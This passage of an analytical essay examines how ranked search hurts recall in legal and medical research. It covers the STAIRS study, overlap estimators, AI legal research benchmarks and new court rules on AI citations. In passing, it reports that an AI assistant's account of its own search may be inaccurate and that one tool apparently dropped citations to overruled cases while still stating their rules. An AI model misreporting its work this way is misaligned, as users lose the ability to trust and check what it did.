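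The wording also varied with the writer's point of view. Critics of the company tended to write "accident", while people who were involved and perhaps at fault preferred phrases such as "unfortunate situation". A search for "accident" therefore over-represented the critics. A lawyer who searches case law in the terms of her own argument risks a similar slant, because judges who rejected that argument may have described the issue differently.

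The study has limits as evidence about legal research today. The documents were letters, memos and minutes, which had no headnotes and vary in vocabulary far more than judicial opinions do. The queries were Boolean, so relevance ranking did not cause the low recall. Salton (1986), a leading researcher on ranked retrieval, replied that STAIRS did offer a ranking feature, that better weighting of words might have improved its results, and that its performance was typical of the automatic systems then in use. According to Blair, Salton considered that performance highly effective. If STAIRS was typical, other automatic systems of the time would also have fallen short for lawyers who need 75% recall.

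### From the objective to a breach of duty

The case that ranking objectives conflict with professional duties can be put as follows:

1. Professional duties extend to documents that the expert has not yet seen.
2. Builders tune rankings to satisfy users with the first few results.
3. A ranking can do this while most of the relevant documents, including some that count against the user, lie further down.
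4. Satisfied users tend to stop, and the list does not show them what they have missed.
5. An expert who uses such a tool in the ordinary way will therefore sometimes fall short of her duty, even when the tool works exactly as its builders intended.

The first premise fits Cochrane's standards and the Declaration of Helsinki best. It holds only partly for Rule 1.1, which requires no more thoroughness than is reasonably necessary, and it doesn't hold for Rule 3.3(a)(2), which covers only what the lawyer knows. The second premise is well documented for PubMed but only a fair guess for commercial tools, whose vendors don't publish their objectives. One reason to believe it is that clicks are a by-product of use, while recall is expensive to measure. Blair and Maron needed six months, a team of eight and almost half a million dollars to measure it on forty requests.

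The third premise follows from arithmetic whenever there are more relevant documents than places on the page. Two findings support the fourth. Blair and Maron's study is strong evidence that users cannot sense low recall, though it included only two lawyers, and in PubMed's logs most clicks fall on the first page.

Low recall therefore breaches a professional duty only sometimes. It does so if a missing document would have changed the advice or if the profession requires completeness for its own sake. If the fifty-one decisions the lawyer missed all restate the rule in the nine she has read, reading them would not have changed her advice.

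### Questions with one good answer

Defenders of ranking can argue that most searches are for one thing, such as a dose, a citation or a case that states a settled rule. A tool that puts it first gives the expert more time for her client or patient. For these searches, optimising the top of the list is the right objective.

But a searcher often can't tell in advance which kind of question she has. She learns that a rule has an exception by finding the decision that created the exception. Medical questions may also depend on very few studies. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* used a set of Cochrane reviews in which the large majority of meta-analyses, calculations that pool results across studies, included only one or two studies. Missing one study could then mean missing half the evidence. A sensible compromise is to match effort to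 the stakes, as the comment to Rule 1.1 does, and to treat a good first page of results as enough only when a mistake would do little harm or be easy to correct.

### The person and the tool

The duty falls on the professional. No disciplinary body can punish a ranking formula, and the National Library of Medicine warns users not to rely on Best Match for comprehensive searches. On this view, the tool has no duty of its own that could conflict with the professional's, and it isn't at fault when someone uses it for a search it wasn't designed for.

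That settles who is answerable, but people can meet a duty only if they can tell when they have done enough. The defence lawyers in the STAIRS study accepted full responsibility for the search, set a target and missed it by a wide margin without noticing. Blair and Maron compare the vendor to a locksmith who sells a combination lock and tells the buyer that finding the combination is her own problem. The words that would retrieve everything exist in principle but may be impossibly difficult to find in practice. Vendors could make the duty easier to meet, without taking it over, by showing users how many matches lie below the first page or which synonyms the search did not try.

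### Citators and Boolean search

Professionals don't rely on one ranked list. A lawyer who has found a useful case can look it up in a citator such as Shepard's to see which later decisions followed or criticised it. Citators are especially useful for finding adverse authority, because a decision that rejects a precedent usually cites it. The citator lists such a decision whatever its vocabulary or its rank in search results.

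A citator needs a starting point, however. If two lines of cases developed without citing each other, looking up every case in one will never lead to the other.

Boolean search is a weaker remedy than its reputation suggests. It found only 20% of the relevant documents for the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study. Blair and Maron explain why with a simple calculation. If a searcher has a 0.6 chance of thinking of a certain word, and a relevant document has a 0.7 chance of containing it, a search for that word finds the document with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the figures for a second word are 0.5 and 0.6, its probability is 0.30. A query that requires both words finds the document with probability 0.42 × 0.30, or about 0.13, if the four chances are independent. With five required words and 0.7 for every chance, the probability is below 3%.

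The paralegals had to add words because some single terms returned more than 10,000 documents. Cochrane's reviewers also use Boolean queries, but they rely heavily on OR. They use it to join many synonyms and subject headings for a disease, do the same for the treatment, and use AND only between these groups. They avoid NOT because it can remove relevant records. This method recovers much of the lost recall but produces a long list that somebody has to read.

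### Reading the whole list

In a systematic review, reviewers usually screen every record that the search returns, so a record's position doesn't affect whether they see it. Ranking is therefore optional and doesn't conflict with their professional duties. The workload is manageable. The University of Newcastle's *Develop a search strategy* quotes the Cochrane Handbook's estimate that a reviewer can screen 500 to 1,000 abstracts in an eight-hour day, so 5,000 records take one person five to ten days.

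Even this does not guarantee completeness. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that searching Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together retrieved 96% of the references included across a set of reviews, but any single review had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its references. The researchers leave reviewers to decide what level of recall is acceptable.

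The reply applies to only a small part of professional work. Neither a lawyer with a hearing next week nor a researcher who has to satisfy an ethics committee this month can read 5,000 search results. They will read part of the list, in the order the tool ranked it.

### Estimating what two searches missed

Someone who reads only part of the literature can search twice in different ways and use the overlap to estimate how much she has missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some fish, for example, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

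Suppose the lawyer's keyword search finds 30 relevant decisions, and a colleague who works separately from the Key Numbers finds 24, of which 12 are also on the first list. The colleague has found 12 of the first 30, or 40%. If her search was no more or less likely to find those 30 than any other relevant decision, then she has found about 40% of all the relevant decisions, and 24 is 40% of 60. In general, if M and n are the numbers that the two searches found and m is the number that both found, the estimated total is

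N = M × n / m

Together they have 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different decisions, so about 18 are missing from both lists.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied this technique to clinical trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, using a MEDLINE search and a hand search. They estimated that there were 160 articles in total (95% confidence interval 158 to 164), so the two searches together had missed about two.

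The lawyer's estimate is much less certain because her samples are small and overlap less. Chapman's version of the formula, which Spoor and colleagues recommend for small samples, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives 31 × 25 / 13 − 1, or about 59, with a confidence interval of roughly 42 to 75, so she may have missed anywhere from none to about 33 decisions.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two searches are independent. They usually aren't, because documents that are easy for one search to find tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that of the 60 decisions, 40 use modern vocabulary and 20 use words that neither searcher thought of. The first search finds 24 of the 40, the second finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The formula gives 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. The searchers have found 32 decisions between them, so they conclude that about 8 are missing,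 when the real number is 28. The estimate covers only the decisions that use modern vocabulary, which leaves out the binding decision on "servicemen".

Two ranked searches of the same database share even more, since they use the same index and often the same signals. Spoor and colleagues got better results because hand searching and a database index fail for different reasons. The hand searchers overlooked articles, while MEDLINE missed those that indexers had classified badly or whose abstracts did not describe the study design. A lawyer could come closer to having two searches with different weaknesses by pairing a keyword search with a citator than by rewording her query. Mart's finding that legal databases share few top results suggests that searching a second database would also help.

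Dependence of this kind makes the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum. If many documents appear to be missing, the searcher has good reason to continue, but if almost none do, she has learned little unless the two searches were very different. The estimate will be too high, however, if she deliberately avoids the words of the first query, because the two sets of results will then have little overlap.

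### Rankings that serve recall

Ranking is well suited to professional duties when the reader intends to find nearly everything and uses the ranking only to decide what to read first. Technology-assisted review, which lawyers use to sort evidence and reviewers use to screen studies, works this way. A person labels some documents as relevant or not, and a model learns from the labels and ranks the rest. The person then labels the top of the new list, and the cycle repeats. The relevant documents come early, and the person must decide when to stop.

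*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) estimates how many documents a search has missed, using a relative of the overlap formula. The method samples the same collection repeatedly and counts the documents found exactly once and exactly twice. In its simplest form, the estimate of unseen documents is the square of the first count divided by twice the second. If 12 documents were found once and 8 were found twice, the estimate is 144 / 16 = 9 unseen documents. Chao's estimator suits searches better than the two-list formula because it allows for some documents being harder to find than others. Its result is again best read as a minimum.

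The reviewers set a recall target and stop when they estimate that they have reached it. In simulations, a cautious version of this rule that used the 95% confidence interval achieved similar recall to earlier methods with less reading. The STAIRS lawyers lacked this kind of stopping rule. They had a recall target of 75% but no way to measure their progress towards it.

Everyday search tools could do something similar. A legal database could offer a second mode that favours recall, expands the query with synonyms, puts controlling decisions first whichever side they help, and estimates how many relevant cases the user has not opened. The existing first page would still be better for a lawyer checking a settled rule.

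## Responsibility for a search done by an assistant

A lawyer who has an AI research assistant do her searching owes her client and the court the same duties as if she had searched herself, but she sees only the sources the assistant kept in its memo. If she had done the search, she would also have seen the titles she decided not to open and noticed when new queries brought up the same cases.

Suppose an assistant's memo answers a lawyer's question about soldiers and radiation and accurately cites nine decisions, but leaves out the 1950s decision that binds her court. If she checks all nine, she has done what most of the new rules on AI in court filings require, but her advice is still wrong.

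### What checking citations can find

A cited answer can go wrong in three ways:

- Fabrication: the source does not exist, or the quoted words are not in it. Anyone who looks it up will find out.
- Misreading: the source is real but does not support the claim, or a court has since overruled it. Finding this takes careful reading and a citator.
- Omission: the answer leaves out a source that would have changed it. The reader has nothing to look up.

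Checking citations removes sources that don't belong, which raises the list's precision, and raises it to 100% if the checker makes no mistakes. It adds no sources, so recall stays the same.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that show the difference. (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, means that a language model answers from documents retrieved by a search.) The researchers tested AI tools on unemployment insurance law in the fifty states, using a survey compiled by hand by attorneys at the US Department of Labor as the benchmark. One question was which states offer an alternative way to assess workers who earned too little in the standard period. The attorneys had listed 38 states, and the researchers added Missouri for the test. The table shows what a lawyer would have after checking every citation perfectly. STARA is a research tool that some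 of the researchers helped to build.

| Tool | States listed | Wrong, removed by checking | Correct states left | Correct states still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 49 | 11 | 38 | 1 |
| Lexis+ AI | 19 | 3 | 16 | 23 |
| STARA | 37 | 1 | 36 | 3 |

The Lexis+ AI list would look good to a checker because 16 of its 19 states are correct, but it includes fewer than half of the states that belong on it. Westlaw's list omits only one state that belongs, South Dakota, but it includes all 49 others, so a lawyer who checks it does nearly the whole survey herself.

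Besides confirming citations, a good lawyer reads the cases that a cited decision relies on and looks up later ones in a citator, and either step may lead her to the missing decision. But these steps are a new search that starts from the sources the assistant chose. A paper's reference list contains only earlier work, so a physician who reads the older trial carefully will not learn from it about the review that later disproved it.

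Retrieval systems tend to miss later documents of this kind. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a system asked whether a drug's approval is still valid. The system retrieves the approval, which closely matches the question, but misses the recall notice, which uses different vocabulary. The paper reports the same failure in all three fields it tested.

### What lawyers must check

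The American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, in July 2024. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. The lawyer must correct errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority, but the opinion doesn't explain how to find omissions. A memo that cites the controlling case but leaves out most of the other decisions against the client could still satisfy the opinion.

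The opinion also allows lighter review of tools made for legal work. A critic in the National Law Review objects that the opinion cites a Stanford study in which such tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of questions. The critic wants lawyers to verify citations, quotations, holdings and case analysis independently, whatever the tool. This standard is stricter, but it too covers only what the answer contains.

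Court rules since then have focused on citations. On 20 November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the 10th Circuit posted a rule requiring everyone who files a document to certify that a person has verified all the authorities and quotations in it. Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that from the start of 2027 the court can strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine for violations.

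Several states have similar requirements:

- Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to make attorneys certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515*.
- Connecticut's judges require filers to verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that violations can end a case.
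- New York's courts issued a guide in October 2026 that lets attorneys use AI without disclosing it but tells them to verify every citation and document it, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).
- In Pennsylvania, a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court was considering a verification rule in November, as Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) describes.

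As reported, none of these rules asks what a filing leaves out.

Bar associations are writing broader guidance. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has separate provisions on verifying AI-assisted work, candour to courts and AI systems authorised to act. A New York City Bar committee wants the Model Rules themselves to include a national framework for AI, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

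Courts have good reasons to address fabrication first. A clerk can quickly establish that a case does not exist, but lawyers can disagree at length about whether a brief should have cited another decision. Nobody could honestly certify that a brief omits nothing relevant. Fabrication may also be the easier problem to solve. Damien Charlotin, a data consultant who tracks court cases with invented citations, found that they have decreased worldwide this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. No comparable count of omitted authorities appears to exist, and a court usually learns of an omission only if the other side or a judge's assistant finds it.

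A rule could still address omissions in a form that lawyers can truthfully sign, by requiring them to certify that somebody searched for controlling adverse authority separately from the assistant that wrote the draft.

### What reviewers must show

In November 2025 Cochrane issued a joint position on AI with three other organisations that set standards for research reviews: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes reviewers ultimately responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. It calls for human oversight and for full reporting of any AI that makes or suggests judgements. According to a library summary, NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, reviewers must also demonstrate that using AI will not compromise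 the review.

The statement's key messages do not explicitly mention missed studies, but the duty to demonstrate that AI does no harm covers them indirectly, because Cochrane's own standards require reviewers to maximise recall. A reviewer who lets an assistant do the searching can hardly meet that duty without some measure of what it misses. Under court rules, by contrast, a lawyer may use any tool and has to justify only the resulting citations.

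The four organisations also support the aims of RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), recommendations for everyone from reviewers to software developers. They want developers to follow RAISE and publish clear information that helps reviewers decide whether to use a tool. To be much help in avoiding omissions, the developer of a search tool would have to report its recall, measured on finished reviews in several fields.

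As with Cochrane's search standards, none of this binds a physician who consults an assistant between appointments.

### Tests of legal research tools

The Stanford study that Opinion 512 cites is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024). LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and its competitors had made similar claims. The researchers preregistered 202 questions, put them to three legal tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand.

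| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

"Hallucinated" covers false statements and citations of real sources that do not support the claim. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it. "Incomplete" means that the tool refused to answer or gave no citation for its key claims, which a user can see at once. It does not mean that the answer left out an important case. An answer that dealt correctly with only part of the question counted as correct, so the 65% for Lexis+ AI may include answers that omitted authority.

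Magesh and colleagues also found that Westlaw's tool stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspected that the software wrote the text first and then left out citations to decisions that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. A lawyer who checked only the citations in such an answer would miss the claim most likely to be false.

These results are for older products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates the vendors' newer assistants, Protégé from LexisNexis (January 2025) and CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters (August 2025).

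*VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, came closer to measuring omissions. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT, three legal products, and lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Graders gave full marks for sources only if the answer included the citations in a reference answer, so an answer that left out the key case lost points. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

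One published example concerns whether the US Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers gave the general rule but said little about its exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% to 100%. The lawyers scored 100% on another question, about selling securities through a "broker", which some of the AI products took to be about real estate, so they looked in the wrong part of California law.

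The lawyers' lower average may partly reflect their shorter answers. Vals AI also let vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders took part.

Afane and colleagues did test the market leaders' survey tools, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions, and reported precision and recall separately.

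| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes to every question | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after the team corrected the benchmark | 94% | 89% |

Westlaw's high recall means little because its precision was no better than that of a system that always said yes. Westlaw and Lexis failed in opposite ways, which their overall accuracy figures (58% and 64%) do not show. Some of the researchers had helped build one of the tools they tested, and they fully corrected the benchmark only for that tool. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so it received less context than the others. The study covers one area of law.

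*From Process to Evidence* (2026), an overview of research on legal AI, concludes that such tests appear slowly while the field changes fast, and that each covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. A lawyer deciding how far to trust her assistant will seldom find a test of its current version.

### A log of queries and rejected sources

A log lists the assistant's queries, the results of each query and the results the assistant did not use. A reader can use it to see whether the search stopped early, used only one side's vocabulary or passed over a contrary source. If the log marks the systematic review as "not opened", the physician can open the review herself. The log cannot show documents that no query retrieved.

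Reading the log of a search that retrieved 200 papers would take about half an hour at ten seconds per title. The evidence that logs help is indirect. When Afane and colleagues investigated STARA's 69 misses, they found that 24 came from two questions. They traced many of these to a word filter that had discarded unusually phrased provisions before the language model could read them. They could do this because they knew how the tool filtered its sources, which a vendor's customer usually does not. Xiao and colleagues' method for auditing a one-sided search also depends on a detailed log. Thomson Reuters advertises research logs as part of its Deep Research product in *How trustworthy content transforms legal deep research*, but this shows only that such logs exist.

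A lawyer must disclose adverse precedent only if she knows about it. The Model Rules define this as actual knowledge, which may be inferred from the circumstances. If an assistant's search log shows that the assistant found a binding adverse decision and dropped it, an opponent could argue that the lawyer must have seen the decision. Lawyers who want to avoid that argument have a reason to prefer a tool without a log, so requiring lawyers to keep and read one would work better than leaving the choice to them.

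### A search for the opposite conclusion

In a new session, the lawyer can ask the assistant for the best authority against her position, and the physician can ask for evidence that the drug does not prevent relapse. This catches omissions that come from the wording of the original question, which was the main cause of low recall in the STAIRS study.

A second, independent search takes the least effort of the safeguards, only a few minutes and one more answer to check. In the earlier example, the tool had a 20% chance of showing a contrary study if one existed. It found none, which left a 44% chance that one existed. If the second search has a 60% chance of showing such a study and also finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to 24%.

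Searching for opposing evidence risks false balance, because the search will usually find some even when nearly all the good studies agree. The searcher therefore has to judge how much opposing evidence there is and how strong it is. No trial appears to have measured how many omissions such a search catches when professionals use it, so the argument for it rests on reasoning and on the evidence that queries shape results.

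### A known set of sources

A specialist can test an assistant the same way they would test a ranking, by checking whether it found sources that any good search should find. This catches systematic failures, such as a missing database, a filter that is too strict or a publisher that blocks the tool, as happened in Al Kalbani's test.

Checking for a few known sources is enough to reveal that a tool has low recall, but not to confirm that its recall is high. If a tool has a recall of 29%, as Lexis+ AI did, and is as likely to find the known sources as any others, it would find all of five known sources about once in 500 tries. Under the same assumption, a tool that finds 74% of the literature would find all of ten known sources about one time in twenty.

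The method is easy for a specialist but harder for a generalist, who has to borrow the list of sources from a guideline, an old review or a colleague. The sources people think of are usually the famous ones, which language models find most easily, so a good score will tend to overstate recall. Experts' lists are also incomplete. Afane and colleagues found that 135 of STARA's 181 apparent false positives were provisions that the Department of Labor's attorneys had missed.

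This safeguard has the best evidence of the four, because every test of recall is a version of it. The tests show that it can measure a tool, but they don't show that professionals who use the safeguard give better advice.

### A second tool

A second tool catches omissions that come from the first tool's index, vocabulary or access. In Mart's comparison of legal databases, the top results overlapped very little, which is good evidence that a second tool will turn up new cases. The overlap between the two sets of results also gives a rough minimum for how much both missed. Using a second tool requires another subscription and a second answer to check.

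Disagreement between tools is a useful warning, but agreement is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Afane and colleagues put 24 questions to each commercial tool twice, once as part of a fifty-state survey and once for three states at a time. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of its answers, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83% in the narrower search. Westlaw AI answered yes to all 24 both times and was wrong on seven. A lawyer who judged the tools by consistency would have preferred Westlaw, though Lexis+ AI was more accurate in the narrower search. Two assistants built on similar language models may also favor the same papers, so a citator or a hand search is a better check than another chatbot.

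Some products are designed to look for omissions. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision* describes Quick Check, a feature that reads a brief the lawyer uploads and recommends additional authority. The vendor's description doesn't include data on how often the feature finds a case that matters.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether citation-checking software, or a lawyer, notices when a brief omits the controlling case. They already test how well such software finds errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) offers a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in legal documents, and *From Process to Evidence* describes a benchmark that uses briefs into which researchers have inserted errors. To test for omissions, researchers could instead delete the controlling case from a sound brief.

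### A checked assistant and a hurried person

Without an assistant, a busy person with an hour to spare would usually do the search. People omit sources too, even when they have plenty of time. The Department of Labor's attorneys spend more than six months on their survey, and the version in the test still lacked nine provisions for Michigan alone. The earlier comparison with GPT-5.5 also suggested that a clinician's own quick search tends to cover fewer studies than an assistant's answer.

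An assistant can also give a professional more time to check the research. If the memo arrives in five minutes, a lawyer with an hour might spend 30 minutes reading its nine decisions, ten on a citator, ten searching for adverse authority and five on the log. Working alone, she might spend the whole hour finding and reading nine decisions and never search for adverse authority. The checks make the first approach better, because without them she would only replace her own omissions with the assistant's.

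The lawyer may not do these checks. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions from a system they had learned to trust, and she will form the same habit with an assistant that is usually right. Checking is also duller than searching, and a client who knows that the memo took five minutes may refuse to pay for 55 minutes of checking. She also learns less when she stops searching, because browsing the results shows her how settled the question is and which judges disagree.

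Senior lawyers have long relied on research by junior colleagues, and they handle the risk by asking what the colleague looked for, what she rejected and what the other side will cite. An AI assistant can answer the same questions, but its account of its own search may be inaccurate, so a log that the software records automatically is better evidence than an explanation the model writes afterwards.

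No experiment appears to have compared assistants whose work is checked with unaided professionals under the same time limit and counted the controlling sources each group missed. The Vals results make it plausible that assistants would do well, at least on questions like those tested. If they did, a lawyer's duty could change, because Rule 1.1 measures her methods against those of competent practitioners. A lawyer who searched alone and in a hurry might then have to explain why she had not used an assistant.
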